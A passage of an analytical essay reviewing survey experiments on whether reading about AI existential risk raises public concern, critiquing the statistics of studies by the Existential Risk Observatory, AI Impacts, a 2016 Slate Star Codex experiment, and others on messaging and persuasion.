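The theory was proposed only after the results were known, and it rests on just four items. With a standard deviation of 18 points, the gap between the op-eds is a little under two standard errors, and it stands out partly because it compares the highest of seven results with one of the two lowest. Researchers could test the theory cheaply by giving two groups the same article with different odds in it.

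Otto Barten has a stake in these results. He is the director of the Observatory, according to the author note on his op-ed with Yampolskiy, and is presumably the Otto who summarised the first round. The Observatory was therefore testing its director's writing and, more broadly, whether its kind of work succeeds. There is no sign that this favoured his op-ed, which had the joint smallest rise in the risk estimate. The Observatory's interest in seeing its kind of work succeed matters more, because an organisation that exists to raise awareness had reason to be satisfied with a design in which awareness was likely to rise.

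### Trusted outlets and longer items

The Existential Risk Observatory concludes that items from trusted outlets work better, and that longer items seem to as well, rather than attributing the differences to chance. For both claims, it pooled the seven English items from the first round with the seven from the second and compared all 14 on the awareness measure.

The evidence that trust matters comes largely from two Fox News items, which were the least trusted in the second round and raised concern the least. If all seven items were equally effective, the two from Fox would rank in the bottom two places only one time in 21. They raised concern by 0.8 points on average and the other five by about 1.4, a gap of roughly two and a half standard errors. The difference is starker in how likely people said they were to vote in a referendum on pausing AI, also on a scale from 0 to 10. According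 to Existential Risk Observatory, that likelihood rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points after the Fox items and by as much as 1.5 after others. If individual changes again had a standard deviation of 2, a range that large would occur among equally effective items only about one time in a hundred.

So the Fox items probably were weaker, at least for some purposes, but distrust of Fox may not be the reason. One Fox item was a laughter-filled exchange in which nobody argued for anything, while in the CNN and CNBC items professors argued for the pause that the referendum would decide. Georgiadis's results also fit the trust explanation poorly. Her participants trusted YouTube channels less than mainstream media, but videos raised awareness more than articles did, and two of her three videos were the ones of Musk and PewDiePie.

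Prolific's users also differ from the public. Peter Wildeford, commenting on Otto's summary, warned that they are well educated and quite liberal, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such a sample would distrust Fox News more than the country does. Even if trust matters, Fox might be the better outlet for reaching its viewers.

The evidence on length is weaker. Longer articles tended to raise awareness more, but the Washington Post article was about as long as the Salon one and did much worse. Among videos the trend was slight, and the first-round CNN video did not fit it. About half of the 14 items were videos, so each trend is based on about seven points, and with seven points a correlation must reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. In the 2016 experiment, the shortest essay did about as well as the others on the day people read it.

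A larger problem is that 14 items are too few to separate the effects of length, outlet, medium, speaker, tone and argument when all six vary at once. The first round had the same problem. Georgiadis found that videos did better than articles by a statistically significant 4.8 points. But all three Dutch items were articles, so part of the gap may be due to differences between American and Dutch participants.

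Commenters on Otto's summary disagreed about why the CNN video had done so well. Geoffrey Miller credited Hawking, who had a reputation for genius and wasn't politically divisive. Jakub Kraus answered that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and hadn't done especially well, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. Kraus thought Barrat was a very good speaker. Either of them could be right, but the result could also be due to the particular 50 people who watched the video.

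The groups may also have differed, since the Observatory ran a separate survey for each item. In the first round, women moved 4.3 points more than men, and people with a bachelor's degree moved 3 points more than others. If one item's group had 20 percentage points more women than another's, that alone would put their averages nearly a point apart. That difference is small compared with the gap between the Time op-eds, but it would have nothing to do with the items themselves.

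### Later and smaller studies

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, also found a rise in concern, this time at a public event at Harvard. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave some participants a "Doomsday packet", a reading on the risks of AI. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive than before, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if there had been a change than if there had not. They were also less confident that anyone can test AI systems for safety, where the same ratio was about 37. For the remaining questions, the data couldn't settle whether anything had changed. The reading may therefore have worsened some opinions of AI more than others, though inconclusive results are weak evidence of that.

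In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson describes a pilot study to try to find out which argument works best. Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. Twenty participants were friends and family, and the rest came from Prolific. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 2% said they had become less concerned.

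Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned". A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average, 1.88. A text reporting that experts are worried averaged 1.52, an analogy with an eight-year-old in charge of much cleverer adults 1.36, and an explanation of why an AI might pursue its goals too literally 1.24. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.18). With 25 readers per text and a standard deviation of about 1.1, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.45 even if all the texts were equally effective, compared with the actual difference of 0.64.

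The story may really be better, and it is worth testing in a larger trial. The expert text's result is also suggestive, because it did at least as well as the two texts that explained how a disaster would happen, even though it relied on authority instead and took readers the least time.

Wilson also reports an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) and takes it to mean that reading the texts had a moderate impact on concern. But that statistic measures how much the four texts differed in their effects. It would be zero if they had all raised concern by the same amount, however large. In a study this small, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.17.

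Wilson did not measure participants' concern before they read the text. He asked them afterwards whether it had affected their concern, with three answer options for an increase and one for a decrease. A participant who found the text interesting but felt about as concerned as before could easily have chosen "slightly more concerned", the answer 27% of participants gave.

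## The case that the survey itself produces much of the rise

In 2024, AI Impacts found that a passage about AI and music changed people's estimates of extinction risk in much the same way as arguments about the risk did. The passage described no danger, so the change may come from taking part in the survey. People may answer differently the second time because they have reconsidered, forgotten their first answer or guessed what the researcher wants to hear.

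### The music passage

Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written up ten arguments for the AI Impacts wiki, and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also seem weak to the public. They polled about 570 people in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Participants estimated the risk, read one of the arguments or the music passage, and said whether they understood it and what they thought of it. They then rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5 and estimated the risk again. Each argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is only two to four sentences long.

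In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% (about 100 people) raised their estimate and 15% (about 75) lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points among people who read a real argument. If the roughly 175 people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the counts alone don't rule out that the arguments had no effect.

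The music passage claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Of the eleven texts, it was third worst at raising estimates but third most compelling. Grace thought it looked a lot like the real arguments overall. She called this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can tell. She also described the polls as small and scrappy, without careful analysis or error checking.

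The compellingness ratings are weak evidence for her conclusion, because the question didn't specify which conclusion the argument was supposed to support. Someone could easily believe that AI will contribute to music and rate that claim a 4 without seeing it as a reason to fear extinction. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3, so small differences decided their order.

The effect on estimates is more relevant, but it is also what we would expect if real arguments had a slight effect. Eight of the ten arguments raised estimates more than the music passage did. But with about 45 readers per text, the order is mostly luck, and a passage as effective as the others would rank in the bottom three 27% of the time. Readers of the music passage had also just been told in an introduction to expect an argument that AI might threaten humanity.

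These results also limit how much of the rise the survey itself can explain. Participants answered the same question twice within minutes, and the introduction made the purpose of the text fairly obvious, so anyone who wanted to please Grace and Young could easily have done so. Yet the average rose by only 1.3 points, compared with about 7 in each round of the Existential Risk Observatory's studies, which also asked people for a percentage twice. If repeated questions and eagerness to please were enough to add 7 points, they should have added more than 1.3 here.

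The comparison is loose. AI Impacts asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, and its participants gave higher estimates, averaging 24%. A news report might also make people feel more pressure to react than a few dry sentences. Still, the most natural explanation for the difference is that an alarming news item affects people in a way that answering a question twice does not.

### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

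Some participants gave their estimates with a slider, some typed a number, and others chose from buttons showing ranges. Those with a slider changed their estimates much more often, in both directions. Grace attributes this to the difficulty of hitting the same number again if you don't remember it. She was more surprised that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as with a text box, because one button covered everything from 5% to 25% and a small change within that range wouldn't show.

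People with buttons also gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agreed. If so, many participants had no settled estimate and worked one out from the numbers they could see.

The argument from expert opinion may have had a similar effect. It was the worst of all the arguments at raising estimates, which Grace found interesting because people constantly cite experts to justify their concern. But the experts cited in the argument often put the risk at up to about 5%, below the median participant's estimate of 11%. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that people tend to overstate their estimates at first, then move towards the experts' number. The results for the two *Time* op-eds fit this guess.

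Unsettled answers increase the number of people whose answers go up even if a text has no effect, as with the Existential Risk Observatory's awareness count. In the main round, 20% went up and 15% went down, so most of the movement could be this kind of noise.

The average has a different problem, because AI Impacts converted button answers to single numbers in order to include them. It used roughly the geometric mean of each range, which is about 2% for the 1–5% button and 11% for the 5–25% button. A person's move from the first button to the second therefore counts as a rise of 9 points, even if their estimate only went from 4% to 6%. If one in seven people made this move, the average would rise by 1.3 points.

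### When the page also listed counterarguments

In the first round, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. A split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Grace and Young eventually attributed the drop to the counterarguments they had listed under each argument. They removed these in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall.

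The published counterarguments are about as detailed as the arguments, and sometimes more so. One argument is that AI will dominate us because humans dominate other animals through superior abilities. Below it, AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. The argument that AI is risky because it will have large impacts takes two sentences and the reply is several times longer, so a participant who saw that page would have read mostly reasons not to worry.

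The reversal seems to be weak evidence for the survey explanation, even though it came from a change in page layout. Respondents who wanted to confirm that AI is dangerous would not have lowered their estimates. Those who did lower them may have guessed that researchers who list objections are hoping for scepticism, but it seems more likely that they found the objections convincing.

The reversal also counts against the explanation that exposure to the topic raises concern. These participants had at least as much exposure as those in later rounds, yet they became less worried. So a text's reasons do seem to matter when some of them are against AI risk, even if it is hard to show that one argument for AI risk is more persuasive than another. The evidence is limited to 40 people, and Grace and Young compared separate rounds instead of assigning people to the two layouts at random. A commenter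 suggested adding a response to each counterargument. If estimates then rose again, people might be siding with whatever they read last.

### Politeness in the 2016 experiment

The placebo group in the Slate Star Codex experiment controls for the effect of answering twice, but perhaps not for politeness, because Alexander's invitation told participants that the essays were meant to persuade them.

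A commenter called suntzuanime argued that participants could easily tell the placebo from the real essays, and that readers of the real ones might have said "yeah I guess" to be polite. Alexander replied that some placebo readers found their essay confusing, so they evidently hadn't recognised it as a placebo. He also pointed out that half the sample hadn't given a first answer that they could later raise, and their final answers were about the same as the others'.

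This second reply is a good answer to one kind of demand effect. Another commenter, sconn, admitted feeling obliged to raise their rating at least a little, because otherwise it would look as if no argument could sway them. Only people who answered twice can feel that pressure, so if it had been common, they should have finished with higher ratings than people who answered once. They may also have felt pressure to be consistent, and the two pressures may have cancelled out, but that would be a coincidence.

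It doesn't answer suntzuanime's worry that people may be more willing to endorse a claim when someone they like has just tried to convince them of it, whether or not they have given an earlier answer. suntzuanime wondered if the result would replicate with a less beloved blogger. The best reply is that many placebo readers also thought they were reading one of Alexander's persuasive essays, so they had the same reason to be polite. But they hadn't been given the argument, so it would have been hard for them to be polite about it.

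The placebo readers who did recognise their essay cause a further problem. One, flockoflambs, was glad not to have to think about the questions again and repeated the earlier answers as well as they could remember them. Another, MarginalCost, at first took the essay for one of the best available arguments about AI risk, and wondered if that meant there were few good ones. The first reader's answers show no effect of thinking again, and the second reader may have become less concerned. If many people reacted in these ways, the difference between the essays and the placebo overstates the essays' effect.

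Thecommexokid wanted another group to answer the questions without reading anything, to show how consistent people's answers are after five minutes and after a month. Comparing this group with the others would show whether the placebo essay had an effect of its own, and how much of the half-point rise comes from answering twice. The results wouldn't undermine the finding that people who read about AI risk ended up more concerned than people who read the placebo, because both groups answered the same questions.

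Alexander's other evidence is the follow-up a month later, when all four essay groups were still more concerned than the placebo group. By then sconn had forgotten their first answers, so they could no longer make sure to show an increase. A passing wish to be polite should also have faded. But the same blogger was asking the questions, and people may have remembered which kind of essay they had read. Alexander hoped they would forget within a year. Two commenters doubted it, and one was quite sure she would still know hers wasn't the placebo.

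### PedroS's count

A commenter called PedroS used Alexander's data to count how many people in each group became more or less concerned. About 50% of placebo readers became more concerned, compared with 62% to 64% of people who read an essay on AI risk. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence for the survey explanation. It would mean that most of the people who became more concerned after reading about AI risk would also have done so after reading the placebo, which was about computer simulations.

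But the count is hard to reconcile with the average rise of 0.5 points. Participants chose whole numbers, so anyone who went up rose by at least one point. Even if nobody had moved by more than one point, PedroS's figures would imply an average rise of about 0.55. Some people moved by three points or more, so the average should have been well above that.

PedroS doesn't say which question the figures cover or how the people with no first answer, about half the sample, were counted. If a spreadsheet treats a blank first answer as zero, all of those people appear to have become more concerned. The table shows the results without them, assuming they made up 45% of each group.

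| Group | Went down | Stayed the same | Went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI risk essays, as counted | 5% | 32% | 63% |
| Placebo, as counted | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| Four AI risk essays, after removing blanks | 9% | 57% | 33% |
| Placebo, after removing blanks | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The corrected figures look much more like those of a normal experiment. Few placebo readers changed their answers, and as many went up as down. The figures also fit an average rise of about half a point. The balance between rises and falls depends on the 45%, which is a guess. If the true share was 40%, then 17% of placebo readers went up and 9% went down. With either share, the essay groups rose far more than the placebo group.

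This explanation of the count might be wrong. For example, PedroS may have combined several questions, which would give people more chances to change an answer. Alexander posted the data, so someone with the file could check this quickly. Until then, the count is not a good reason to believe that half of the placebo readers became more concerned.

### How large demand effects are

Mummolo and Peterson found that participants answered no differently when told the hypothesis. They also offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported it, which changed the answers of some people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In an experiment about whether the United States should attack a country developing nuclear weapons, the bonus increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points. It had no detectable effect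 on participants from Qualtrics, a survey company.

Many participants in Mummolo and Peterson's study weren't paying attention. A sizable share couldn't pick the hypothesis out of a list even after being told it. In *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), Sood says he thinks this may be why the study found no demand effects. If so, the study's reassuring result applies better to paid survey-takers than to the readers of Slate Star Codex, who volunteered and mostly finished a long essay.

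It is also easier to help the researcher in a study of AI risk, because the reader only has to choose a higher number. Whether readers do this therefore depends on whether they want to help, and most may not care enough.

Mummolo and Peterson also estimated a worst case. They identified people who had guessed the purpose of one experiment, about 38% of the sample, and looked at how they responded to the next. The effect was 6 percentage points larger among these people than among the rest, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. If the whole difference came from trying to help the researchers, it would inflate the average effect by two or three points on a scale of 100, from about 18 to 21. Mummolo and Peterson concluded that this would rarely matter except in studies of very small effects.

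Some effects in AI risk studies are very small. The table compares the average rises with a demand effect of 3% of the scale.

| Study and measure | Average rise | 3% of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, risk estimate | 1.3 points | 3 points |
| Slate Star Codex, concern | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023, risk estimate | 7.6 points | 3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023, concern | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

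A demand effect of this size could explain the whole rise in the AI Impacts poll and about half of the rise in 2016, but only a quarter of the Existential Risk Observatory's rise in concern and about 40% of its rise in the risk estimate. These figures assume the worst case, and the best evidence is that demand effects in ordinary survey experiments are close to zero. But the worst case comes from experiments in which people answered each question once, and asking them again might make the purpose more obvious and the effect larger.

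The evidence on repeated questions is mostly reassuring. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found that also asking people the question beforehand made little or no difference to the measured effects in six studies. Jordan and colleagues found that it made the effects slightly smaller. They had expected more bias when the two questions were close together, as they are in AI risk surveys, but concluded that asking twice works even in very short surveys. If people generally exaggerated their second answers to please the researcher, the effects should have grown.

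However, these studies measured the difference between two versions of the material, which cancels any rise from answering twice. So the findings support the 2016 comparison between the essays and the placebo more than they support the Existential Risk Observatory's before-and-after rises.

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes testing for demand effects by creating one on purpose and measuring how much people's answers change. In a study of AI risk, researchers could add a sentence to the instructions telling some readers that the essay is expected to make people more concerned, and telling others the opposite. If the two groups gave nearly the same answers, the much weaker hints in an ordinary survey could hardly explain a rise of a whole point. A large difference would show that politeness could have caused the original rise, but not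 that it did.

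## The case that content matters

If the topic alone raised concern, a reassuring text about AI would raise it about as much as an alarming one. The studies so far hardly tested this, though people's estimates did fall when AI Impacts happened to list counterarguments on the page. Other researchers have deliberately compared opposite messages about AI, but about its ordinary effects, not extinction. Some have also varied a text's style, its persuasive technique, or the harm it describes. The text often made a clear difference in these experiments, but it is less clear that the reasons it gave did.

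### Opposite messages about one topic

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read a paragraph on how AI could help the environment, for example by cutting buildings' energy use about 8% by 2050. Two others read that AI could harm it, because adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

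People who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive paragraph raised the average by 20.5 points, and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. So one paragraph put the two groups of readers 50 points apart, a quarter of the scale.

The average of the two changes is a rough estimate of the paragraphs' shared effect, including that of the topic. Half the difference between the two changes shows how far the direction of the message moved people above or below that average.

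| Question | Positive text | Negative text | Shared effect | Effect of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 | −4.4 | ±25.0 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 | −4.3 | ±6.2 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 | +4.6 | ±10.9 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 | +0.6 | ±4.8 |
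| How informed people felt (0 to 100) | −4.3 | −5.0 | −4.6 | ±0.4 |

The last row shows a nearly pure topic effect. People felt less informed about AI and the environment after reading about it, whichever side the paragraph took. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that many of them had never tried to reconcile AI's energy use with its potential to save energy. On every other question, the side the paragraph took mattered more than the effect both sides shared.

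The row on humanity is the hardest to explain if only content matters. The negative paragraph was about electricity, yet it made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The positive paragraph barely made them more optimistic. This looks like the general alarm that Johnson and Tversky produced with newspaper reports of deaths. Brodeur and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation, that the positive text was about buildings while the negative one was about AI in general.

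They also varied the source, crediting each message to either a scientist or a news article, which made almost no difference. The positive message raised ratings of AI's environmental effect by 20.4 points when credited to a scientist and 20.7 when credited to a news article. The source affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. This is weak evidence against the Existential Risk Observatory's view that trusted outlets work better, although people may distrust an unnamed news article less than they distrust Fox News.

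If participants want to please the researcher, comparing opposite texts will exaggerate the difference between groups, whereas in a comparison of two alarming texts the bias would cancel out. Mummolo and Peterson's worst-case estimate of this bias, about 3% of the scale, would be 6 points here. That is more than either effect on support for regulation, but less than a third of either effect on beliefs about the environment.

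The readers also didn't just repeat what they had read. When Brodeur and colleagues asked what the text said about AI's environmental impact, answers averaged above 70 for the positive message and below −70 for the negative one. The readers' own views averaged about 29 and −21, so they had understood the message but only partly agreed with it.

A survey experiment in May 2024 used longer texts and a broader subject. Its 3,165 American participants read either a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, one on its risks, or only a one-line definition of AI. The two articles covered the same areas of life. On education, for example, one described lessons tailored to each student, and the other said students might no longer learn to write. The articles influenced both what people expected from AI and whether they supported developing it.

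A very short text seems to do much less, and naming the danger isn't enough to move many people. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested single sentences, some of them alongside pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no such sentence, 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

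These results are hard to reconcile with Salem's original interpretation, that an essay raises concern by bringing AI risk to mind. A text about AI's benefits also brings AI to mind, but its readers did not respond as if they had read a warning. However, the two kinds of text also argue for opposite conclusions. A reader who simply shifted towards the text's conclusion would have changed their view as much as one who checked the reasoning, so the experiments don't show that better reasons would have changed anyone's view more.

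### Different harms

Texts that present AI as dangerous can also differ in the harms they predict. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation.

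Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, all on existential risk, all on immediate harms, or all on benefits, while a control group saw none. To keep the style and political slant constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. This avoids the problem in the Existential Risk Observatory's studies, where changing the outlet always meant changing the article.

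In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and their rating for immediate harms by 0.18. In the third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, though the 0.12 increase was no longer significant after a correction for the many tests. So people responded most to the harm in the headlines, but roughly half to two-thirds of the effect carried over to harms the headlines were not about.

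Both sides can use this result. A spillover that large suggests that much of a frightening text's effect comes from making AI as a whole seem more dangerous. The rest of its effect depends on what the text describes. The question's wording may also explain part of the spillover, because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who has just read that AI may escape human control could reasonably decide that it is capable of more in general.

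Results on other measures were less consistent. In the second experiment, headlines about existential risk led people to rate immediate harms as 0.42 points less serious on a scale from 1 to 10, but 0.36 points more likely. Neither effect was statistically significant after the correction, and neither appeared in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. People in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

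The size of the main effect may matter more to the exposure explanation than the distraction results do. Five headlines contain hardly any argument, yet they raised the existential rating by 6% to 7% of the range of a five-point scale, and by about 3% in the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale. In the 2016 experiment, average concern rose by about 6% of the scale's range after people read whole essays. This is a loose comparison, because the questions and audiences differed and the control group for the headlines read nothing. Still, if arguments caused most of the essays' effect, it would be surprising for five headlines to come this close to it with hardly any.

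The other two studies of harms were about what would make people act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, described one in a funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Polls show that most people worry about AI and want more regulation, but few join a campaign or contact a politician. The Lab proposed to randomly assign people to read about different harms, including job losses, surveillance, warfare and existential risk, and then see whether they would sign a petition or join a group.

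The trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. Human extinction came last with 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured action as well as stated willingness.

The index gives the top harm a score of 100 and shows the order of the harms and the relative distances between them, so a score of 100 against 14 doesn't mean that seven times as many people acted. The same scores could come from a gap of twenty percentage points in petition signing or a gap of three. Chance would also produce some of the spread. If the trial had eight groups, as in the plan listed on Manifund, each had about 430 people. If a quarter of them signed, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about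 3 percentage points, so two harms would need to be about 6 points apart before signatures could reliably separate them. The index combines more information than signatures alone and may be more precise, but a campaigner needs to know the gap in signatures.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* has a similar but more serious problem. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, by showing people four at a time and making them pick the most and least compelling. Each respondent did this 15 times. This method has an advantage over ordinary ratings because it prevents people from giving everything a high score. But it produces a ranking however little the messages differ in their effects.

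Suppose a message about jobs would raise everyone's chance of writing to a politician from 5% to 7%, and one about extinction would raise it from 5% to 6.9%. If people could sense the difference, they would choose the jobs message every time, and it would win by the largest possible margin. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total, which makes the order reliable but doesn't show how much the messages differ in their effects. People also had to predict which messages would influence them, and their predictions may be wrong.

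Existential risk ranked fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although *From Catastrophic to Concrete* calls it the weakest theme across all demographics. One message also greatly lowered the average for mental health. It was written as a line from a story in which an AI is a good therapist until the speaker starts to doubt what is real. Without it, the theme's score rose to about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Each theme had only three messages, so a single clumsy one can change a theme's rank, including that of existential risk.

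### Why willingness to act is a different question

Extinction could be among the best themes for worrying people even if it is the worst for getting them to act. The 2016 experiment and the Existential Risk Observatory's main questions measured concern or perceived risk, while Social Change Lab and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* measured willingness to act on that concern, such as by signing a petition or going to a meeting.

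Greater concern about a risk may not lead to more action. Someone can be terrified of extinction but see no way to help prevent it. A data centre that will raise local electricity bills is a smaller worry, but residents can object at a planning meeting. In Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and harms that were already happening moved people more than future ones. An essay about superintelligence is more likely to frighten readers than anger them, and it describes something that hasn't happened.

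The low score for extinction is bad news for anyone who wants to build a mass movement around it. But it isn't evidence that extinction texts fail to raise concern, and Hoes and Gilardi found that they do raise the perceived risk. Nor does the score show whether one argument for extinction risk works better than another, because everyone in that group read about extinction.

### Stories and tone

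For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward and colleagues wrote short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each had one version about an individual victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one of them.

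Every story raised concern, and those about an individual raised it significantly more. This is roughly what we would see if both explanations were partly right, with all the texts raising concern and the better-written version raising it further. The size of the difference matters, because even a very small one can be statistically significant in a large study. With about 900 people per version, a tenth of a standard deviation would be enough for significance.

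Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this vividness accounted for the extra concern. The analysis can't fully establish that vividness caused the concern, because the experiment didn't assign people to find a story vivid. Readers might instead have called a story vivid because it had worried them. The difference in concern between the two versions doesn't depend on this analysis and is better established.

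The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Unlike the others, it was hypothetical, which suggests that writing about extinction can be compelling even though there are no real cases to report. But it is hard to focus on an individual victim in a text about everyone dying without changing the subject. The nerve agent story is about a weapon that humans control, so it gives a different reason to worry about AI than an essay on machines that resist shutdown.

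Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, varied the tone of articles that were explicitly about existential risk. Her experiment had 1,200 American participants in four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article discussed only the risks, another was hopeful and described efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

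The fearful article raised the perceived risk most, followed by the mixed and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the fearful article's readers rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share choosing 1 was a third of the control group's. If there were 300 people in each group, the difference between 2% and 9% would be nearly four standard errors, so the fearful article certainly had an effect. The evidence that it had a larger effect than the other two articles is weaker. The differences among the four groups were statistically significant, but one of those groups was the control, so the test could be significant even if the three articles were equally effective.

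All three articles raised support for regulation above the control group's level, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Support was slightly higher among readers of the hopeful article, which Johanna attributes partly to their finding it more credible and being more convinced that regulation would work. Readers who felt fear were also more inclined to support regulation, but the fearful article lost some of its effect because people believed it less. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the fearful article.

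Which text works best can therefore depend on what readers are asked. Reading about promising safety work may lower someone's estimate of the danger but make them keener on regulation, because it makes the problem look smaller and the solution look better. An experiment that measured only concern would rank the hopeful article last, even if it raised support for regulation.

The articles differed in more than tone, though. The hopeful one included information about risk reduction that the fearful one left out, and that information is a reason to think the danger is smaller. Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory commented that, with one article for each tone, some other feature of the articles could explain the difference in results. Johanna also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. I would trust the finding that all three articles beat the control more than their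 ranking.

### Searching for the most persuasive approach

Perhaps these differences are modest because people tried only a few texts. AI models make it possible to test approaches on a much larger scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to people in Britain about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments had 14,779 participants, and the average conversation took seven minutes. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

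In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which measured only attitudes, further training aimed at persuasion made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of prompt changed their persuasiveness by up to 27%. If essays about AI risk could improve by as much, one that would have raised concern by 0.6 points might raise it by about 0.75 with a better approach, or 0.9 with intensive optimisation. Those gains would be worthwhile, and most of the experiments on AI risk could easily have missed them. But essays may have less room to improve, because they can't answer each person's objections as an AI in conversation can.

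In the newer study, participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies. In one, the AI supplied facts about the issue. In others, it stirred people's emotions, helped them plan how they would sign, or led them from small commitments to larger ones. A combined strategy let the AI choose among all these techniques.

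Every strategy raised the share of people signing. The least effective raised it by 16.2 percentage points, more than two-thirds of the 23.7-point rise from the combined strategy, which was the most effective. The differences were statistically significant, but Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to changing behaviour this way is getting people to engage at all, rather than finding the right technique. This view is close to the exposure explanation, and it comes from a far larger experiment than any on AI risk.

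Relative to the average effect, the same eight strategies differed more in how they changed attitudes than in how they changed signing. They raised support for the petition by between 0.02 and 0.25 standard deviations, with an average of 0.15. That range is one and a half times the average effect, while the range for signing was less than 40% of the average. Even with only 600 people per strategy, chance would typically produce a range of about 0.12 standard deviations among eight equally good strategies, so the variation in attitudes seems to be largely real.

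Supplying facts was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. The strategies that people said taught them more also tended to change attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not tend to get more signatures (−0.16). The first experiment gave similar results.

Concern about AI is an attitude, so this is probably the best evidence that content affects it. If people responded only to the topic, we would not expect a conversation full of facts to change their minds more than an emotional one about the same petition. The learning result calls for some caution, since people who have changed their minds may assume afterward that they learned something. But the researchers assigned the strategies at random, and the advantage of facts doesn't depend on what people said about learning.

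The result for supplying facts may not carry over to a choice between two good essays, because that strategy was compared with strategies that relied on something else. The 2016 experiment tested only long explanations, not an essay that appealed to the reader's identity instead. If facts matter, serious essays might all do well because they supply them, and so look equally effective.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how much a strategy changed attitudes and how much it increased signing. The correlation was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across the 15 combinations of models and conversation types in the first experiment. This is weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because with only eight strategies, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, and a moderate relationship could go undetected. The reversal for facts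 is more convincing because it appeared on both outcomes in the same people.

They found a plausible reason for the split. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A trial that counts signatures may therefore mainly measure what gets sympathisers to act. If this applies to Social Change Lab's results, the ranking of harms is weak evidence about which text would worry a sceptic.

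### Different reasons for the same conclusion

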